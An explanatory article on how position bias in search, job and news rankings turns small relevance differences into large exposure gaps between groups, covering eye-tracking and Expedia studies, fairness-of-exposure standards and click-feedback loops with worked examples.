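# How position bias and click feedback widen exposure gaps between groups in search and job rankings

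## What are position bias, exposure and implicit feedback?

Position bias is the tendency of people to look at and choose items near the top of a list because of their position. It occurs in web search, online shops, hotel sites, job boards, social feeds and other lists ordered by software. A high position is therefore valuable regardless of which person or item holds it. Exposure is the attention that an item, or a group of items, can expect from its positions. Most sites also record implicit feedback, which is what people do with the list, such as clicking, reading or saving items, as opposed to ratings they give on purpose.

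Suppose an employer needs a payroll accountant and types those words into a recruiting site.

### From a search to a ranked list

The site first retrieves the profiles that match the search words and location, perhaps 400 out of two million. It then scores each one, sorts them by score and puts the top of the list on the first page. The score can be a simple sum. In an example from *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022), a university admissions officer adds up each applicant's school grades and two test results, then reads applications from the highest total down. Other systems learn the formula from past cases. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016), a dissertation on hotel search, describes how travel sites fit a function that predicts the next click or booking from a hotel's past clicks and bookings, its price and quality, and its match with the traveller. A recruiting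 site can do the same with profile views and messages.

The score is an estimate of relevance, the probability that a user would want an item if they looked at it. If an accountant has a relevance of 0.8, 80% of the employers making this search would want her once they had read her profile. Sites don't know the true relevance, so they sort by their estimates.

The rule that items should go in order of falling probability of relevance is the probability ranking principle, and the argument for it is short. Write v(j) for the examination probability, the chance that the employer looks at the profile in position j, and p(j) for the relevance of whoever stands there. The number of suitable people she can expect to come across is then

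v(1)p(1) + v(2)p(2) + v(3)p(3) + …

Suppose a candidate with relevance 0.6 is directly above one with 0.8. Swapping them changes the total by (v(j) − v(j+1)) × (0.8 − 0.6), which is a gain as long as people look at higher positions more often. If the employer always reads the first profile and reads the second 63% of the time, she sees an expected 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.8 = 1.10 suitable people in the wrong order and 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.6 = 1.18 in the right order. Any list that is out of order can be improved by a swap like this, so the sorted list is the best one. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, point out that this works for any v that falls with rank, so the site need not know the exact curve. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives a version for an employer who reads down to a depth not known in advance. Wherever she stops, the sorted list has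 put the largest expected number of suitable people above that point.

Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle follows from certain assumptions and fails without them. He traced the main problem to treating each item separately from the rest. Suppose 60% of employers who search for "analyst" want a financial analyst, 40% want a data analyst, and the pool has ten of each. Every financial analyst then has relevance 0.6 and every data analyst 0.4, so sorting by relevance puts all ten financial analysts first. Employers who want a data analyst don't see one until position 11. Across all employers, the average position of the first suitable candidate is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5. If the site alternates the two kinds, starting with a financial analyst, the average drops to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) gives a similar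 example with documents, in which a mixed list beats the sorted one once the independence assumption is dropped.

A textbook chapter, *Probabilistic Retrieval*, adds two more conditions. The probabilities must be accurate, though in practice they have to be estimated from data, and the proof covers only a single query, so it doesn't guarantee performance across many. The sum also counts the benefit to the employer, not to the candidates. Singh and Joachims doubt that a rule devised for finding books in a library is still enough when the items are people, who have a stake in where they rank.

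### The evidence for position bias

The swap argument holds only if v falls with position. This is hard to check from ordinary logs because good items are usually already at the top, so a click on the first result may be due to its position or its quality. To separate the two, researchers change the order of the results without telling users.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) extended their 2005 work in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*. They had Cornell undergraduates answer ten questions with Google while an eye-tracker recorded where the students looked. In the first phase, which produced usable recordings from 29 students, participants looked at the first and second results nearly equally often but clicked the first far more. They looked less at results below the second, less again from around the sixth or seventh, where the visible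 screen usually ended, and much less after the tenth, where the page ended.

For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students and routed their searches through a server that could alter Google's results page. One group saw the normal order, one saw the top two results swapped, and one saw all ten reversed. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked. On swapped pages where the judges preferred the top result, students clicked only the top result 15 times and only the second once. Where the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked only the top one 10 times and only the second 7 times. If clicks had depended only on quality, the second split would have been roughly the reverse of the first. A significance test put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 3 in 1,000. These results come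 from a few dozen clicks by a handful of students, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size.

The quality of the results had some effect on students' behaviour. In the reversed condition they looked further down the list, and the average position of a click moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But the results they chose were still somewhat worse, by the judges' ranking, than those chosen in the normal condition. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (largely the same team), also reported that choices were strongly biased towards higher links, even when the text under them was less relevant.

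In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski report a German replication that ran the three conditions with 25 students in 2016. Position again had more influence than relevance on where people looked, but, unlike in the original study, relevance had far more influence on what they clicked. When the researchers moved Google's first result to the bottom of the page, about half the participants still clicked it. In its usual place it received up to 80% of clicks. These results also call for caution. Most of the students were in library and information studies or related subjects, which may include courses on web searching, and they rated the results themselves after each task, when they already knew what they had picked. In both studies, moving a result down reduced its clicks.

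Ursu analysed a much larger field experiment at the travel site Expedia. Between November 2012 and June 2013, Expedia showed some travellers its usual ranking and others hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches, about a third of them randomised. In the random lists, hotels in the top five places were still 6.2 percentage points more likely to be clicked than hotels in position 21 or below. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20. But among hotels in these lists that had been clicked, the chance of a booking did not vary with position. Under Expedia's usual ranking, hotels near the top were more likely to be clicked and, once clicked, more likely to be booked. Ursu takes this as a measure of how misleading ordinary logs are, because part of the apparent effect of position in them comes from better hotels being ranked higher.

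Expedia released only searches with at least one click and oversampled those that ended in a booking, so the data cannot show what share of all visitors click on anything. Comparisons between positions within the random lists are more reliable. In the dissertation, Ursu estimated the average effect of position at $2.64. The later journal article, also called *The Power of Rankings*, revised this to $1.92, which is lower than earlier estimates from studies without randomised rankings.

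Two habits could produce this pattern. Employers may stop scrolling before they reach an accountant in position 30, who then goes unread whatever the profile contains. They may also trust the site's ranking, so that an accountant in position 2 gets read but still loses to a weaker one in position 1. The Google experiments point to trust, since the students looked at both of the top two results and chose the first, but Joachims and colleagues did not observe the students' motives and offer trust as a conjecture.

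The Expedia data suggest that hotels lower in the list get fewer clicks because travellers have to scroll to see them. A hotel's position made no difference once a traveller had opened its page. Ursu also tested whether people clicked high-ranked hotels because they expected them to be better. Expedia reserved certain positions in the list for adverts for unnamed discounted hotels. An advert moves the hotels below it down one place without changing their order, so it gives travellers no new information about quality. The hotels that moved down still lost clicks. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, models the same data on the assumption that travellers see the first few hotels, then decide whether to scroll for more, and that many stop before they see the later ones. Recruiters, who search for a living, may not behave like students and holidaymakers.

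### Two models of a click

The usual way of putting position into a formula is the position-based model:

probability of a click in position j = v(j) × relevance

Two accountants, each with relevance 0.6, are ranked first and fourth. If employers always look at the first position and look at the fourth 43% of the time, the first accountant gets a click in 60% of searches and the other in 26%. The first accountant gets more than twice as many clicks, although the two profiles are equally good.

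If the same candidates appear in position 1 for half the searches and position 4 for the other half, dividing their click rate in position 4 by their click rate in position 1 cancels relevance and gives v(4)/v(1). Because the model multiplies v by relevance, it also implies that more relevant candidates gain more clicks from moving up. Going from v = 0.5 to v = 1 adds 40 clicks per hundred searches for someone with relevance 0.8, but 10 for someone with relevance 0.2. Greminger found a pattern in the same direction at Expedia, where position mattered more for hotels with desirable features, such as a low price. He cites studies of search advertising that found the reverse, with position mattering less for popular adverts. He guesses that people using a general search engine often already have a destination in mind.

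The formula assumes that position alone determines whether a user looks at a result, and that position has no further effect once they have looked. The second assumption fails when users trust the top result because of its rank. The cascade model drops the first assumption. It assumes instead that users read from the top, consider each item in turn and leave at the first one they like, so the chance of reaching position j is the chance that every item above it failed to satisfy them. If three accountants in a row each have relevance 0.6, their click probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096. How much attention the third accountant gets therefore depends on who is ranked above her. If the two candidates above her each had relevance 0.1 instead, her click probability would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 ≈ 0.49.

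Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations of the resulting clicks. The cascade model fitted best for the early ranks, and a simple decay of attention did not fit well. Neither model fully describes how people read results. In the eye-tracking data of Joachims and colleagues, students who clicked the first link had already glanced at the second in 57% of cases. The cascade model is also a doubtful description of hiring, because an employer drawing up a shortlist of five has no reason to stop at the first good profile. Most work on exposure uses the position-based model, partly because it allows each position to have a single fixed value.

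### Exposure

With a value v(j) for each position, exposure is an average. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, define the exposure of an item as the attention it can expect over all the positions where the system might put it, and the exposure of a group as the mean over its members:

exposure of item i = sum over j of (probability that i is in position j) × v(j)

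exposure of group G = (sum of its members' exposures) ÷ (number of members)

Using mean exposure keeps a large group from looking well served merely because it is large. An exposure gap is the difference between two groups' mean exposure, and it can be reported with or without adjusting for differences in relevance.

The most common choice for v is 1/log₂(1 + j), which comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search result quality. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) uses an exponential curve instead, v(j) = γ^(j−1), where γ is a "patience" factor between 0 and 1. The table compares the logarithmic curve with two exponential ones, one for a patient reader and one for an impatient reader.

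| Position j | 1/log₂(1 + j) | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

On the logarithmic curve, an accountant who ranks first in half of all searches and fourth in the other half has an exposure of (1.00 + 0.43) ÷ 2 = 0.72. A group of two people who always rank second and fifth has a mean exposure of (0.63 + 0.39) ÷ 2 = 0.51.

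The logarithmic curve is a convention. Zehlike and colleagues note that even the base of the logarithm is open to choice, although changing it multiplies every value by the same number and so leaves the ratios between positions unchanged. The shape of the curve matters much more. Position 6 is worth 36% of the top place on one curve in the table and 3% on another, so the same list can produce a mild exposure gap or a very large one depending on which curve the analyst chose. Measured attention also drops abruptly at the bottom of the screen and the end of the page, which no smooth curve reflects. The logarithmic curve probably gives too much weight to positions far down the list. It gives position 50 a value of 0.18, while in data that Ursu cites from a similar travel site, people considered only the first page in 67% of searches. The accuracy of an exposure figure depends on the curve, and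 sites can replace the convention with their own measurements from eye-tracking or from swapping items between positions.

### Implicit feedback

*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) distinguishes ratings that users give explicitly from a history of what they viewed and clicked. The second kind is implicit feedback, which is inferred from behaviour. Clicks are the most familiar example. Others include dwell time (how long someone stays on a page), scrolling, purchases, and rewording a query after a disappointing page of results. On a recruiting site, employers give implicit feedback when they open a profile, spend time on it, save it or write to the candidate, and candidates give it when they reply.

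Sites use these signals because they are plentiful, easy to collect and require no extra effort from users, but they are hard to interpret. Joachims and colleagues review earlier studies in which reading time indicated interest in news stories, and another in which it was a poor indicator of relevance in search because it varied so much between people and tasks. A click on the top-ranked accountant reflects both her merit and her position. A missing click is even harder to interpret, because the employer may have read the profile and passed on it or never scrolled that far, and the log is the same in both cases. Any system that learns its next ranking from such logs has to handle this ambiguity.

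Clicks carry information about relevance if they are read as comparisons between results. Joachims and colleagues reasoned that someone who skips the second result and clicks the third has probably seen both and prefers the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule can only produce evidence that a lower result should have ranked above a higher one, and it produces no evidence about results below the last click.

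## How can a small difference in relevance become a large difference in exposure?

A sorted list uses relevance only to order people. Exposure then depends on position alone, so the drop in exposure from third place to fourth is the same whether the two people differ in relevance by 0.01 or 0.5. A large exposure gap can therefore appear even if a site's relevance scores are all correct and it has never learned from clicks.

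### Six applicants for one job

Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six applicants for a software engineering post. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The averages are 0.79 and 0.76, a difference of about 4%. Sorting puts the men in positions 1 to 3 and the women in positions 4 to 6. On the logarithmic curve, total exposure is then

men: 1.000 + 0.631 + 0.500 = 2.131

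women: 0.431 + 0.387 + 0.356 = 1.174

On a scale where the top place is worth 1, mean exposure is 0.71 for the men and 0.39 for the women, so the women get 45% less. Singh and Joachims put the figure at 30%, which doesn't match their own curve if it means a share of the men's exposure. It is probably a difference in points, rounded either from the 0.32 difference in mean exposure or from the 29-point difference between the men's share of all exposure on the page (64.5%) and the women's (35.5%).

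The size of the gap also depends on how fast attention falls. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, list 1/j as another common choice of position weights. The table applies these weights and the two exponential curves from the previous section to the same six people.

| Curve | Men's exposure | Women's exposure | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/log₂(1 + j) | 2.13 | 1.17 | 45% |
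| 0.8^(j−1) | 2.44 | 1.25 | 49% |
| 1/j | 1.83 | 0.62 | 66% |
| 0.5^(j−1) | 1.75 | 0.22 | 88% |

*Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with four gig workers, in which exposure halves with each position down the ranking. Two workers from a "blue" group score 0.92 and 0.91, and two from a "red" group score 0.90 and 0.89. All four are equally good, and their scores differ only because of a bias in the training data. That bias creates a gap of just 0.02 between the groups' average scores, but the red pair gets 75% less exposure than the blue pair.

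The employer gains very little from having the list in the right order. Discounted cumulative gain, which here is the number of suitable people she can expect to come across on the logarithmic curve, is 2.58 for the sorted list of six. Reversing the list, so that the weakest woman comes first and the strongest man last, would lower it by only 1.6%, to 2.54, but would shift the 45% shortfall in exposure from the women to the men. The order matters much less to the employer than to the applicants because its effect on her total depends on how much they differ in relevance, which is 0.05 at most, while their exposure depends only on their position.

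### When the gap appears

The example is extreme in that every man scores above every woman. Suppose the averages were still 0.79 and 0.76 but the scores were more spread out, with the men at 0.98, 0.79 and 0.60 and the women at 0.95, 0.76 and 0.57. The sorted list would then alternate between men and women, and the women's shortfall on the logarithmic curve would drop from 45% to 25%. The exposure gap therefore depends on how large the difference between the groups is compared with the differences within them.

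In real data, the groups may overlap enough that the problem almost disappears. Singh and Joachims also tested their measure on 25 news articles from two sources, using readers' ratings as the measure of relevance. The smaller source's first article ranked only fifth, but across the whole list the two sources' exposure was already almost proportional to their relevance.

Sorting magnifies small differences in relevance between groups but shrinks very large ones, because there is a limit to how much more exposure one group can get. With three people in each group, the logarithmic curve can give one group at most 2.131 ÷ 1.174 = 1.82 times the exposure of the other. If the men were three times as relevant as the women, a sorted list would still give them only 1.82 times the exposure.

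Small differences in relevance matter more when the same ranking is shown repeatedly. If one employer sees the men first, the harm to the women is limited, but a site that always sorts by the same scores puts the men first for every employer. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) makes this point about search engines, where a fixed ranking keeps putting certain documents in prominent places even when the others are nearly as relevant.

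### A front page for 51% of readers

A large gap in exposure can arise even when the groups don't differ in quality. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, imagine a news site with ten articles from right-leaning sources and ten from left-leaning ones. Of the readers, 51% want to read only the right-leaning articles, and the other 49% want to read only the left-leaning ones. Each right-leaning article therefore has a relevance of 0.51, and each left-leaning one has a relevance of 0.49. Sorting by relevance puts the right-leaning articles in positions 1 to 10 and the left-leaning ones in positions 11 to 20.

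Morik and colleagues describe the exposure gap only as "much larger" than the gap in relevance. On the logarithmic curve, the average left-leaning article has an exposure of 0.25, 45% less than the average right-leaning article's 0.45. On the 1/j curve, it has 77% less. Like the employers looking for a data analyst, left-leaning readers have to get through ten unwanted items before they reach one they want. If the site tossed a coin for each visitor to decide which side went on top, then on average the two sides would get equal exposure and visitors would see 0.6% fewer articles they want.

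This gap exists because every reader gets the same front page. If the site could identify each reader's politics and put the preferred side first, both sides would average about 0.35 in exposure, and readers would find more of what they wanted. Personalized lists don't help the six applicants, though, if employers' preferences don't divide as clearly or the site can't identify them.

Morik and colleagues also ran a simulation with 30 articles on a shared page, in which the site's estimates converged on each article's true relevance. Clicks were still nearly as disproportionate to relevance as when the site ranked articles by raw click counts. Accurate estimates did not remove the gap, because sorting articles by those estimates caused it. Morik and colleagues suggest that such a page could drive left-leaning readers away and encourage polarisation, but the simulation did not test that.

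### Three standards for sharing exposure

We can only call these gaps too large if we have a rule for how large they should be, and Singh and Joachims propose three. In these rules, Exposure(G) and Relevance(G) are the average exposure and relevance of group G's members. Clicks(G) is the average of each member's exposure × relevance, which is the group's click rate under the position-based model.

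Equal exposure, which they call demographic parity, ignores relevance:

Exposure(A) = Exposure(B)

Proportional exposure, which they call disparate treatment, lets a more relevant group have more, but only by as much as it is more relevant:

Exposure(A) ÷ Relevance(A) = Exposure(B) ÷ Relevance(B)

Proportional clicks, or disparate impact, applies the same idea to what people get out of being seen:

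Clicks(A) ÷ Relevance(A) = Clicks(B) ÷ Relevance(B)

A site can usually meet any of these standards by rotating between several orders. For the six applicants, the best way to reach equal exposure is to alternate men and women down the list, with a man first in half the searches and a woman first in the other half. The table shows what each standard requires on the logarithmic curve.

| Ranking | Women's exposure against men's | Women's clicks against men's | Loss to the employer |
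|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 45% less | 47% fewer | none |
| Equal exposure | equal | 4% fewer | 0.4% |
| Proportional exposure | 4% less | 7% fewer | 0.4% |
| Proportional clicks | almost equal | 4% fewer | 0.4% |

The sorted list fails all three criteria, equal exposure, proportional exposure and proportional clicks, but each requires a different replacement. Equal exposure and proportional clicks give almost the same result here, because two groups with the same exposure get clicks roughly in proportion to their relevance. Proportional exposure counts relevance twice, since the less relevant group gets less exposure and also gets fewer clicks for the same amount of exposure. This matters little when relevance is as close as 0.79 and 0.76. If every member of one group had relevance 0.60 and every member of the other 0.40, proportional exposure would give the first group 1.5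 times the exposure and 2.25 times the clicks, while equal exposure would give it 1.5 times the clicks.

The employer loses more suitable candidates under equal exposure when the groups differ widely in relevance. Singh and Joachims change the scores in their example to 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 for the men and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 for the women. Equal exposure still requires alternating men and women, but the employer now loses 21% of her expected suitable candidates instead of 0.4%. Proportional exposure would give the men about 40 times the women's exposure, which is impossible with any order of six people.

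Singh and Joachims (2019) deal with this by enforcing the rule in one direction. Barely relevant items have to go somewhere on the list, so they always get more exposure than they merit. The rule is therefore violated only when the more relevant side gets more than its share. They also let the site choose how relevance translates into merit. If a site set merit equal to the square of relevance, for instance, the men in the original example would be entitled to 8% more exposure than the women instead of 4%.

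Making a ranking fairer by one standard can make it less fair by another. Morik and colleagues simulated viewers from real film ratings and ranked 100 films from five studios. When they steered the rankings towards clicks in proportion to relevance, exposure could become less proportional to relevance. *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (2022) gives an example in which each item gets exposure in proportion to its merit, but one item would do better with another's allocation.

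A standard may have to hold in every list or only on average. The coin toss on the news site gives both sides equal exposure over a day, but each reader sees one side listed above the other. *Scoring Is Not Enough* (2026) describes both ways of measuring the gap and compares averaging across lists to a long session in which a user sees several of them. That comparison fits a news reader who comes back every morning better than an employer who fills one vacancy from one search.

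Exposure may also not lead to attention. Patro and colleagues describe two employers who each see three workers, with 60%, 30% and 10% of their attention going to the three positions. The first employer's list has a red worker above two blue ones, and the second's has a blue worker above two red ones, so both groups have a total exposure of 1.0. But suppose the second employer is prejudiced and skips the blue worker at the top. She reads the two red workers as if they were first and second, so the red group's attention rises to 1.5 and the blue group's falls to 0.4. The ranking still passes a test of equal exposure, because the test counts a position the same whoever holds it.

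Studies of recruiting sites often use a simpler measure called Skew, which compares a group's share of the top results with its share of the candidate pool and needs no attention curve.

### When a site knows less about one group

So far we have assumed that the scores are equally informative about everyone. If they aren't, a group can lose exposure even when both groups have the same average relevance.

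Suppose a recruiting site ranks four accountants by the share of employers each is likely to suit. Two have long histories on the site, which show that one suits 90% of employers and the other 10%. The other two joined last week, so the site scores both at 0.5, the average for people with similar profiles. Each pair averages 0.5, but the veterans rank first and last, while the newcomers rank second and third. If the four positions receive exposure of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, the veterans get 1.43 in total and the newcomers get 1.13, or 21% less. An employer who reads only the first profile sees neither newcomer. The gap arises because attention falls fastest near the top, so the first and last places together get more exposure than the two in the middle.

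In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Rastogi and Joachims give an extreme example in which a college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The college has plenty of data about the 10,000 majority applicants. Its model gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 chance. It has little data about the 2,000 minority applicants, and the model gives them all a 0.1 chance. Staff read applications from the highest estimated chance to the lowest and admit each qualified applicant they find. They can expect to fill the 500 places after reading about 556 applications, all from the majority group.

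The minority applicants are at least as strong on average as the majority applicants. The model predicts that 200 of the 2,000 minority applicants (10%) and 990 of the 10,000 majority applicants (9.9%) are qualified. Its scores are calibrated, so one in ten applicants with a score of 0.1 is in fact qualified. If the college instead held a lottery among all qualified applicants, about 84 of the 500 places would go to the minority.

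Rastogi and Joachims use that lottery as their standard. Wherever the reader stops, she should have found the same fraction of each group's suitable candidates. This is stricter than the exposure standards in that it applies at every stopping point. In a test with simulated data, a ranking with proportional exposure put the well-known group's confident high scorers at the top, its low scorers at the bottom and the other group in the middle. Exposure balanced over the whole list of 61, but anyone who stopped early would have missed most of the group in the middle.

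The simulations also varied how sharp the model's scores were for the second group. As they became nearly as sharp as the first group's, the sorted list's total unfairness across all stopping points fell by 83%. Another test used Alabama census data to find people earning more than $50,000. There, too, sorting by calibrated estimates split the missed candidates less evenly between white and Black residents than a ranking built to meet the lottery standard did. Income is only a stand-in for a trait such as job qualification.

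A site may know less about some people than others. Patro and colleagues attribute this to the length of a person's record on the platform, which favours established workers and sellers over new ones. Rastogi and Joachims mention students who have no grades in advanced courses because their schools don't offer them. The missing information doesn't mean that the person is a worse candidate in either case.

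Uncertainty can also increase a group's exposure. *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies a dating platform on which software agents start conversations on a user's behalf, and proves that noisier scores give a group more exposure when few people are selected. The effect depends on how the site handles the noise. Suppose two groups have the same true abilities and the site picks everyone who scores at least two standard deviations above average. If the scores are exact, 2.3% of each group qualify. If a group's raw scores contain as much noise as signal, the scores spread out more and 7.9% qualify, many of them by luck. If the site allows for the noise by pulling the scores towards the average, as a calibrated model does, only 0.2% qualify. Leshchikova and colleagues find that raw and adjusted scores err in opposite directions, so we can't assume that the group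 with less data always loses exposure.

### Is it fair to sort by true relevance?

One can accept all of the arithmetic and still deny that there is a problem. On this view, if the men really are more relevant, they should come first and get the exposure that comes with first place. Singh and colleagues defend a version of this view, although two of the three wrote the six-applicant example. They write that if merit were fully visible, ranking by it would be both fair and in the employer's interest. They consider a ranking unfair only when someone with more merit is treated worse than someone with less, however large or small the difference in merit.

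Singh and colleagues think it would be highly unfair always to rank an applicant with a 3.9 grade average above one with a 3.8, but only because such a small difference is weak evidence of who is better. They propose that if A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, then A should get treatment at least as good as B's with probability ρ. Suppose a man's estimated relevance is 0.78, a woman's is 0.77, and there is a 55% chance that he is more relevant than she is. Under this rule, he should rank above her in about 55% of searches, but a list sorted by estimated relevance puts him above her in all of them.

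A site that relied only on employers' verdicts about the two people themselves would need more than 13,000 verdicts on each to tell 0.78 from 0.77 at the usual 95% level. Pooling evidence from similar profiles helps, but much of that evidence is then about people like the applicant rather than the applicant. So even if the defence of sorting by known merit is sound, it may apply to very few of the close comparisons that produce the largest amplification.

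Even if merit decides who ranks first, the defence doesn't explain why first place should get 2.8 times the exposure of sixth. That ratio comes from how people read lists. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) contrasts the rule that better items should get more exposure with a stronger rule, under which items of similar relevance must also get similar exposure. If two applicants both have relevance 0.80, a site that always breaks the tie the same way gives one an exposure of 1.00 and the other 0.63. This meets the first rule, because no worse candidate ranks above a better one, but it breaks the second.

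Relevance may not be the same as merit. It is the share of employers who would want a candidate, so it includes their prejudices. Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that the men's small advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased, but they don't pursue the point. If so, the scores would measure relevance accurately, and sorting by them would push the women down for the other 97% of employers too. The proportional standards would not fully correct this, because they use the same relevance as their target.

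Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, suspect that the field adopted relevance as its measure of worthiness out of convenience. Researchers developed the concept to help searchers find what they want. An employer may value a candidate who will stay for years, a candidate may value being seen by employers who are likely to hire her, and the site may value whatever keeps people on the page. Ranking by each of these can produce a different order, so any score has to favor some interests over others. What someone is worth to others also differs from what she deserves, perhaps for her effort. Zehlike and colleagues likewise observe that most definitions of fair exposure that consider merit accept the score without question, although what counts as merit depends on one's idea of equal opportunity.

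Balagopalan and colleagues list five conditions that relevance scores should meet before anyone uses them to share out exposure. More worthy items should score higher, and scores should stabilize as data accumulates and vary little between runs. The ratios between scores should also match the ratios between true values, and unbiased scores should be available for every item. The researchers trained a ranking model on simulated clicks, using two artificial datasets and one of Wikipedia articles. The scores met the first three conditions and failed the other two. For individual items, the correlation between estimated and true relevance was between 0.09 and 0.27, below the researchers' passing mark of 0.3. The availability test was harsh because it compared continuous predictions with true labels that came in a few fixed grades, and the two could hardly have had the same distribution.

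The estimated averages for whole groups were much more accurate. In the Wikipedia data, the true ratio between the two groups' relevance was 1.04 and the estimated ratio was 1.02, so a standard that compares groups could have used the scores with little error, but one that compares individuals could not. The experiment took the true relevance labels as its measure of worth, so it tested whether a site can recover relevance from clicks, not whether the person employers most often want is the one who most deserves to be seen.

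## How do clicks and dwell time feed back into relevance estimates?

The exposure gaps described so far can arise even if a site never changes its scores, but most sites update them regularly. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe a cycle in which users' responses to one list become training data for the next.

A recruiting site ranks accountants for an employer, who examines some of them and clicks a few. The site logs the clicks, retrains its model on the log, and ranks the accountants again. Unless the site corrects for position bias, the model treats differences in clicks caused by rank as differences in the accountants' relevance.

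### Ranking by click count

Morik and colleagues describe a simple version of the feedback loop, which they call the naive algorithm. A news site starts the day with 20 articles, each with a read counter at zero. The first visitor sees them in random order, and every later visitor sees them ranked by total reads. If the first visitor reads the third article, the second visitor sees it at the top. That one read doubles the article's exposure on the logarithmic curve, from 0.50 to 1.00.

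A missing click looks the same whether a visitor rejected an item or never saw it. For example, an accountant with a relevance of 0.5 might be in position 4. Out of 100 employers, 43 look at her entry and about 22 click it. Of the 78 who don't click, 57 never saw the entry and 21 saw it and rejected it. All 100 employers look at an equally relevant accountant in position 1, so all 50 missing clicks there are rejections. A system that treats every missing click as a rejection will count the 57 employers who never saw the accountant in position 4 as having rejected her.

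Now take two groups of accountants, A and B, who all have a relevance of 0.5. In every search, someone from group A is in position 1 and someone from group B is in position 2. The click rates are

group A: 1.00 × 0.5 = 0.50

group B: 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.315

A system that ignores position bias estimates that group B is 37% less relevant, so it keeps group A on top, and next month's log shows the same two rates. More data make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Testing the model on new clicks from the same site wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because people in group B get clicks in 31.5% of searches as long as they stay in position 2.

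### When can a lower candidate overtake?

Write r(1) for the relevance of the candidate in position 1 and r(2) for the one below. With each search, the upper counter grows by v(1)r(1) on average and the lower by v(2)r(2). The lower candidate catches up in the long run only if

v(2)r(2) > v(1)r(1), or r(2) ÷ r(1) > v(1) ÷ v(2)

On the logarithmic curve, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.58, so she has to be 58% more relevant than the person above her. If his relevance is 0.5, hers must be more than 0.79. If his is more than 0.63, hers would have to be above 1, which is impossible.

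Even a candidate who is relevant enough to overtake the one above her does so slowly. A candidate with relevance 0.8 in position 2 gains about 0.005 clicks per search on one with relevance 0.5 in position 1, so she needs about 2,100 searches to make up a deficit of ten clicks. The relevance ratio needed to overtake falls further down the list, to 1.26 between positions 2 and 3, 1.16 between 3 and 4, and 1.04 between 10 and 11. Click counting is therefore worst at correcting mistakes at the top, where they matter most. If attention instead halves with each position, the required ratio is 2 throughout the list.

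These are averages, and luck can change the order while the counts are small. Suppose the two candidates are equally relevant and an employer's clicks on them are independent. If the lower candidate is one click behind, she has a 46% chance of ever drawing level. If she is ten clicks behind, her chance is about 1 in 2,300. A more relevant candidate who is still below the threshold, with relevance 0.75 against 0.5, has a 34% chance of drawing level from ten clicks behind. If she takes first place, her lead becomes very hard to reverse. The final order depends partly on relevance and partly on who got the first few clicks.

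### Why lock-in is different from growth

The accountant in position 1 has an exposure of 1.00 and the one in position 2 has 0.63, however many searches are run. After 100 searches, they have about 50 and 32 clicks. After 10,000, they have about 5,000 and 3,155. The gap grows from 18 clicks to 1,845 only because there are more searches, so a chart of the totals would misleadingly look like a runaway process.

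The position curve limits the exposure gap no matter how many clicks accumulate, and the gap stays constant as long as the order of the list does. A constant gap can still do lasting harm, since the person in second place gets 37% less exposure than the person in first every day. The gap can grow from round to round only if something other than the click counts changes, such as the order of the list, the scores that newcomers start with, or who remains on the site.

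If a site displays click totals, users may choose an item because others did, which adds to the advantage of its position. Ranking by clicks per showing instead of total clicks avoids rewarding items merely for being old, but it doesn't remove position bias. The rates in the example are still 0.50 and 0.315.

### What happened in the simulations

Morik and colleagues tested click counting on a simulated news page with 30 articles. Each article and each visitor had a political position on a left-to-right scale, and each visitor also had a degree of openness to other views. Visitors were more likely to want articles close to their own position, and the chance that they looked at an article followed the logarithmic curve.

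The researchers compared the site's estimate of each article's relevance with the true value. The error of the naive estimate, which is the raw click rate, settled at around 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and more visitors didn't reduce it. An error of this size is consistent with the position curve. For example, 29% of visitors look at an article in position 10, so if its relevance is 0.4, its click rate settles near 0.12, which is 0.28 too low. When the researchers instead divided each click by the probability that a visitor looks at that position, the error approached zero.

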